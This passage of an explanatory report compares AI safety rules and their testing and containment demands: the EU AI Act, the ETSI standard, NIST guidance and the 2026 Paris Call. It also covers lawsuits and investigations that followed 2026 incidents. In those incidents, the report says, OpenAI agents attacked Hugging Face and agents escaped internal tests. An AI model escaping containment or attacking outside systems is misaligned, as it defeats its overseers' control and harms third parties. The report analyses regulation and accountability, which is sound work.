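Ideally, a vendor would supply an assurance case for its model that customers could build into their own assurance cases. Barrett and colleagues found that customers would benefit from this but that leading developers do not provide it. Until developers do, the parts company has to base its "never" claims on controls it can inspect.

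### What current rules require

The EU's AI Act sets different duties for high-risk systems and general-purpose models. Under Article 15, high-risk systems must resist outsiders' attempts to alter their behaviour by exploiting vulnerabilities. According to the text reproduced by activeMind.legal, developers must include, "where appropriate", measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control several kinds of attack, including inputs designed to make a model err. This wording allows for containment measures but doesn't specify any. A separate article on risk management requires developers to test high-risk systems before selling them.

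These duties do not apply yet. An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed many of them, though National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) warns companies not to treat it as a general pause. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 15* lists the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone uses such as employment and credit, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products already subject to EU safety law. The parts company's assistant probably falls outside both groups, but a version that ranked job applicants would fall into the first.

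Article 55 covers the general-purpose models that the Act treats as posing systemic risk. Their developers must carry out and document adversarial testing, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its infrastructure from cyberattack. A voluntary code of practice from 2025 describes how to comply. The Act explicitly requires testing but leaves containment as one possible way to reduce risk. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal challenges and shortcomings in both Article 15 and Article 55.

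ETSI's standard, first published as TS 104 223 and adopted as a European standard in December 2025, is the most useful of these documents for the parts company. It requires testing before release and before deployment. It requires the company to give an AI system only the permissions on other systems that it needs to function. If the company relies on human oversight to control a risk, it must build and verify technical measures that support the oversight. The standard recommends independent testers but does not require them. It also states that a higher level of risk will remain in AI systems despite controls.

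In the United States, guidance from the standards agency NIST is voluntary. Its 2023 AI Risk Management Framework recommends that organisations evaluate and document a system's security and have a way to deactivate it. NIST's 2024 draft on the misuse of foundation models, AI 800-1, includes advice on red-teaming. CDT (2024), a US technology policy group, commented that this advice should call for subject experts and realistic deployment environments. CDT also pointed out that a developer's risk assessments and guardrails may not apply to products other companies build on its model.

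The Paris Call of November 2026 is a political declaration, published by Government.nl as the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). In it, developers promise to support independent evaluation of their models "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", recognise the importance of rigorous internal red-teaming, and commit to mechanisms for shutting down models, including during training and internal use. A shutdown mechanism limits harm only after somebody notices a problem, and OpenAI did not notice its agents' attack on Hugging Face while it was happening.

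The Dutch government's page lists nine governments and nine companies as signatories. An earlier list, in the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), had six governments and ten companies. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, reports that the United States, China, Google and Meta had not signed, and that the French safety group CeSIA thinks the declaration lacks enforcement power. The declaration sets no shared limits on risk.

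| Rule | Legal force | Testing | Containment |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, high-risk systems | Binding from December 2027 or August 2028 | Required | Possible, but not specified |
| AI Act, general-purpose models with systemic risk | Binding, with a voluntary code | Adversarial testing required | Possible, but not specified |
| ETSI standard | Voluntary | Required by the standard | Required by the standard, through limited permissions |
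| NIST guidance | Voluntary | Recommended | Mainly a way to deactivate the system |
| Paris Call | Voluntary | Promised where appropriate | Shutdown mechanisms only |

### Legal action after the containment failures

The incidents of 2026 have also led authorities to use existing law. California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that inadequate safeguards made the attack on Hugging Face foreseeable (Los Angeles Times, 2026, *California sues OpenAI*).

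The US Federal Trade Commission is investigating whether Anthropic and OpenAI broke consumer protection law. *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (CBS News, 2026) reports that the agency sought documents about incidents and safeguards. It later demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Axios, 2026).

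On 4 December, Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, possibly that month. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It is unclear whether the AI Act covers these incidents, because the agents escaped from internal tests. *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that some lawyers think the Act's research exemption applies.

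If courts ask what a developer could have foreseen, its assurance case may become evidence. A record of assumptions the developer checked would help its defence, but a record of an alert that staff read and dismissed, as happened at OpenAI in June, would weaken it.
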